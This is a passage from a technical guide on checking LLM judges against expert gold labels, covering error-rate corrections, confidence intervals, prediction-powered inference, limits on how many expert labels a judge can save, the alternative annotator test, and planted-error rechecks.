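true difference = reported difference ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

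A judge will rank two models correctly, apart from random error, if it accepts good work more often than bad and its error rates are the same for both models. The evaluator needs gold labels for both models to check whether the rates are the same.

Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with one model's divisor can distort the comparison. In the biology comparison described earlier, Mistral Large's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind Qwen 2.5. Using the divisor for Qwen's answers (0.38) for both models widened the false deficit to 33 points, and the confidence interval still excluded zero. Sharing a divisor also failed on maths questions, even though the judge's rates for the two models weren't significantly different. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the corrected score put it 8.9 points behind.

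Fiedler advises measuring the rates separately for each model, publishing them with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim if the rates are poor or unstable. Switching to whichever correction gives the best-looking result does not fix the problem.

### A fresh sample, graded blind

Correcting a judge's scores with gold labels for an older model can make the scores less accurate. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work, while people accepted 8.3%. Correcting the 18.8% with a true-pass rate of 90% and the false-pass rate of roughly zero from earlier systems would have given 21%, which is further from the human figure than the raw score.

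Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on answers from older, weaker models grade answers from newer, stronger ones. They trained three models with three different methods to compare answers to olympiad-style maths problems. All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on those answers recovered between 0.3 and 7.6 points. General-purpose models may be affected differently from these specially trained judges, but the Remote Labor Index judge, a general-purpose agent, also did worse on newer models' work.

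The sample also has to be drawn at random from all the work the judge graded. If experts check only the work that the judge passed, they learn how many of the passes are wrong, but they can't find good work that the judge rejected.

The experts shouldn't know which model produced the work or how the judge graded it. The files given to the judge shouldn't name the author either, because a false label was enough to change scores in the KAIST experiment. Removing names is easy, but it leaves the model's style unchanged.

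Several experts should grade each output, because one expert's mistakes can noticeably distort the measured acceptance rate when good work is rare. If 8.4% of a model's work is acceptable and a single expert wrongly accepts 2% of the rest, the measured rate rises to about 10%. A majority vote of three such experts would wrongly accept only about 0.1% of the unacceptable work, if their mistakes are independent.

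Using a model to produce the gold labels defeats the purpose of checking a judge against them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. If both models overlook the same kind of flaw, the judge's mistake is counted as a correct verdict.

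Expert grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, warns that a new group of experts would give different scores and that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts it used before. A partial solution is to mix some old outputs in with the new ones. If the new experts grade the old outputs more harshly than their predecessors did, the organisation can tell a change in standards from a change in the models.

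### Why an agreement rate isn't enough

Many papers validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the judge tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, often because a correct answer lacked detail.

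The table compares it with a judge with a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 12.3%. These are roughly the rates that the Remote Labor Index figures imply for Opus 4.8, although the 90% is an assumption. The third judge fails everything.

| | Legal judge | Remote Labor Index example | Judge that fails everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-pass rate | 85.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| False-pass rate | 3.2% | 12.3% | 0% |
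| Agreement with people | 88.3% | 87.9% | 91.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0 |
| True rate | 72.0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reported rate | 62.1% | 18.8% | 0% |

The first two judges have almost the same agreement rate, but one lowers the score by ten points and the other more than doubles it. The useless judge has the highest agreement rate of the three.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

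kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In October 2026, Google recommended measures of this kind in guidance on auditing judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the guidance's warning that a lenient judge can look accurate if most of the test items are valid. *Build an expert judge*, another Google guide, from Chrome for Developers, sets a target kappa of at least 0.61. The Remote Labor Index example and the judge that fails everything would miss that target, but the legal judge would meet it even though its score is ten points too low, so kappa can't replace the two rates.

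Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far off a judge's score can be at a given agreement rate. If the judge agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time, its score can be up to ten points too high or too low. The raw scores are then sure to rank two models correctly only if the models are more than 20 points apart. To guarantee the right ranking for models two points apart, the judge would need to agree with the labels more than 99% of the time.

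### The correction and its margin of error

Rearranging the pass-rate equation gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For the Remote Labor Index example, this is (18.8% − 12.3%) ÷ (90% − 12.3%), or about 8.4%. The result is close to the human figure of 8.3% only because the false-pass rate came from that figure. An evaluator would have to estimate both rates from a sample, and the estimates would be uncertain.

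Lee and colleagues give a formula for the total uncertainty. Leaving out small adjustments for limited samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[R(1 − R) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F) ÷ a + T² × P(1 − P) ÷ b] ÷ (P − F)²

Here *R* is the reported rate, *T* the corrected rate, *F* the false-pass rate and *P* the true-pass rate. The judge alone has graded *n* outputs, and experts have graded *a* failures and *b* successes. The margin for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

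Suppose the judge grades 240 outputs and experts grade a separate random sample of 109, in which they find 100 failures and 9 successes.

| Source of uncertainty | Margin it adds on its own |
|---|---|
| The judge graded only 240 outputs | ±6.4 points |
| The false-pass rate comes from 100 failures | ±7.6 points |
| The true-pass rate comes from 9 successes | ±2.1 points |
| All three together | ±10.1 points |

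The corrected score is therefore 8.4%, with a range from 0% to about 18%. The method is rough this close to zero, but a better one would still give a wide range. Reporting only the 8.4% would leave out most of the evaluator's uncertainty.

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks the first source of uncertainty and takes little effort. Shrinking the second requires experts, who would have to grade about 1,440 failures to bring the ±7.6 points down to ±2. Failures matter more than successes here because most of the model's work is bad, so a small error in the false-pass rate affects many verdicts. With these figures, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the experts' time gives nearly five failures to grade for each success. Successes would matter more if the model usually succeeded.

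Confidence intervals that leave out the judge's errors are much too narrow. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passed 90% of the answers that should pass and 30% of those that should fail. For most values of the true pass rate, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while an interval that accounted for the judge's errors contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the intervals that accounted for these errors were 18 to 27 points wide.

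A small number of human labels can reduce error more than a large panel of models. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a correction that used five human-labelled datasets and cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

### Prediction-powered inference

The formula above handles pass-or-fail verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method that also works for averages such as a mean rubric score. It takes the judge's average and subtracts the judge's average error, as measured on the outputs that experts have also graded:

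estimate = judge's average on the other outputs + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the shared outputs

Suppose experts accept 9 of the 109 outputs and the judge accepts 20. The judge's score is then 10.1 percentage points too high (11 ÷ 109). Subtracting this from 18.8% gives 8.7%.

When the judge is poor, this adjustment is very noisy. A refined version therefore takes a weighted average of the adjusted estimate and the experts' own average, which here is 9 ÷ 109, or 8.3%. The best weight for the adjusted estimate depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. Here it is about 39%, which gives a combined estimate of 8.4%.

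The next table shows each method's margin of error, given the same 109 expert grades and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±5.2 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.3 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The correction formula performs worst because it uses the experts' grades only to measure the judge's accuracy and discards the share of work the experts accepted.

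Lee and colleagues compared their formula with human grading in the same way. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, its accuracy must be above about 85% for the formula to beat human grading. At 90% accuracy, the formula beats human grading only when the model's true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

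The correction formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference: it can stay accurate when the experts' sample contains a different share of good work than the test does, perhaps because the sample came from easier tasks. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer in that case. The formula still requires the judge's two rates to be the same in both sets, which is a large assumption when the graded model has changed, as the Remote Labor Index showed.

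Neither method can make up for a judge that can barely tell good work from bad. On Fiedler's biology questions, a version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output, which might help when a judge grades spreadsheets well but 3D models badly.

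### How many expert labels a judge can save

A better statistical method might seem likely to make most expert grading unnecessary. Dorner and colleagues proved that for the strongest models it can't. They first showed that the gain from any unbiased method depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, written as ρ:

effective number of labels ÷ actual number of labels ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

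If ρ² is 0.5, each expert label can do the work of at most two, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

Under their main theorem, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds at the task. In that case, using the judge can save at most half of the expert labels. The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random choice of outputs for the experts to grade, and an unbiased estimation method.

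The comparison between agreement and success implies that the judge is no better than the model. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own agrees with the gold labels exactly as often as it answers the questions correctly.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, and the judge correctly grades 90% of its good answers and 90% of its bad ones. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. ρ² is 0.39, so even unlimited verdicts would save at most 39% of the labels.

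This matters most when a company releases a model that is better than its predecessors, because every available judge may be weaker than the new model. Expert labels are also hardest to get then, since few people can grade the work. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could reduce the number of labels needed further, by up to a factor of four, but such a judge is rarely available for the best model.

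Experiments on the MMLU exam and on chatbot conversations supported the limit. Adding model grades helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

The theorem doesn't cover the Remote Labor Index example, because the judge agrees with people 88% of the time and the model succeeds only 8% of the time. The more basic formula does apply, and it gives a ρ² of 0.30, so the judge could save at most 30% of the labels. A judge whose agreement rate is far higher than the model's success rate can still save very few labels when nearly all the work is bad.

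The limit may not apply when checking an answer against a key is much easier than solving the problem, because the judge can then be far more accurate than the model it grades. An evaluator can also choose which outputs the experts grade instead of sampling evenly, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely saved more than half of the labels at the frontier either.

### The alternative annotator test

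*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model judge can replace human annotators. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

The evaluator leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats the annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

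Calderon and colleagues tried several ways of prompting six models. For nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed. With a basic prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, where people compared chatbot conversations, or SummEval, where they scored summaries written by models. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, reports a better result. Its panel of judges beat all three experts with no allowance for cost.

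Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for comparisons with experts, so with enough data a model judge could win on nearly 20 percentage points fewer items than an expert and still pass.

The original test requires the same people to grade the whole sample, which is often impractical for long projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a set margin, which is 10% by default.

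Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35.3% of the combinations of model and dataset, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each combination. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of work is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Passing Calderon and colleagues' test shows that a judge can stand in for the group of experts about as well as a typical member can, but the judge's score may still be biased. Suppose half of the work is acceptable and each expert is right 82% of the time, with mistakes equally common in both directions. The judge is right 85% of the time, but all its mistakes are false passes. It would agree with an expert 72% of the time, while two experts would agree with each other 70% of the time, so it could well pass the test. Yet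 the judge would pass 65% of the work, while the experts' mistakes would cancel out and give the correct pass rate of 50%.

The test therefore helps an evaluator decide whether to use a judge, but they still have to measure the two rates before publishing a level.

### Improving the judge before measuring it

Any change to the judge's prompt can change its error rates, so improvements have to come before validation. The easiest improvement is to give the judge fewer things to check. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that a judge can return the same verdict every time while its reasoning varies, and recommends using ordinary code for everything that code can check.

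*Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combination of strategies did best, reaching 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. Its agreement was 7.5 points higher than without the strategies. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same combination, at about 15 times the cost. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant gain. These strategies can make a cheap judge competitive, but even the best judge got 29% of its verdicts wrong.

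Some attempts to remove bias can't work even in principle. Suppose a judge's long answers keep winning comparisons. They may win because the judge likes length or because they are better, and the comparisons alone can't settle which. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved this for the standard model, in which a verdict depends on:

apparent quality = true quality + bias × length

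If an analyst assumes a larger bias towards long answers and lowers the estimated quality of each long answer to match, the predicted verdicts stay the same. More comparisons therefore can't separate the bias from real differences in quality. A ranking "corrected" for length reflects the analyst's assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

Xu and colleagues describe two checks on a judge's bias towards elaborate wording. The evaluator can show the judge the same content in a short and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the presentation. Or the evaluator can use a few answers of known quality to test whether correcting for the bias helps. With at least ten such answers, this second check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials. Across 15 judges, the correction helped five cheap models find considerably more of the best answers but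 did nothing for frontier models, which didn't have this bias.

The judge may also not know the right answer, which is why it helps to supply a reference answer. Singh, Xu and colleagues cite 2025 research by Krumdick and colleagues on the need to choose these references carefully. A good reference helps human graders too. In *Beyond Case Law*, two authors without specialist legal knowledge graded answers against official ones and reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other. But a wrong reference misleads both the judge and the people checking it, so an expert should review the references first.

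### Planted errors and rechecks

A validation applies only to one judge, with one prompt, grading one model's work, so evaluators should fix the judge's exact version and record its prompt and settings. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing the judge is likely to shift absolute scores more than pairwise results. A new version is therefore a particular problem for claims based on absolute scores.

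An evaluator who replaces the judge can reuse the existing expert grades by running the new judge on the same outputs and measuring its error rates against them. Grading a new model requires new expert grades, because that model may fail in ways the old sample doesn't contain.

Between rounds of expert grading, an evaluator can check the model grader cheaply by planting errors. The evaluator takes work that experts have accepted, damages it in a known way, and mixes it with the normal outputs. Xu and colleagues did something similar by assembling answers from statements they knew to be true or false, so they knew the correct ranking without human graders. For freelance design projects, an evaluator could replace a sound 3D model with a misshapen one and leave the attractive picture unchanged.

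A judge that misses planted errors isn't ready to use, but even a judge that catches them may still miss natural errors, which tend to be subtler. In *Judging the Judges*, the five judges correctly preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version 88% to 100% of the time, but none agreed with the gold labels on more than 71% of ordinary comparisons. The share of planted errors that a judge passes is therefore likely to be lower than its real false-pass rate, and using that share in the correction formula would leave the score too high.

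Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance recommends other routine checks: grading the same output several times, using separate judges for separate criteria, and comparing at least two models' verdicts. A growing gap between the models' verdicts can reveal, without immediate human review, that one of the models has deteriorated. However, two judges with correlated errors can become too generous together, and the gap would then stay small.

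Each major release of a graded model therefore needs a new set of expert grades, even if the set is small. If experts graded 50 random outputs from a model with a true pass rate of 8%, they would reject about 46. A judge with a false-pass rate of 12% would wrongly pass five or six of those, compared with one or none for a judge whose rate was still 1%. Fifty grades are too few to correct a score precisely, but they would usually be enough to show that the old error rates no longer apply.
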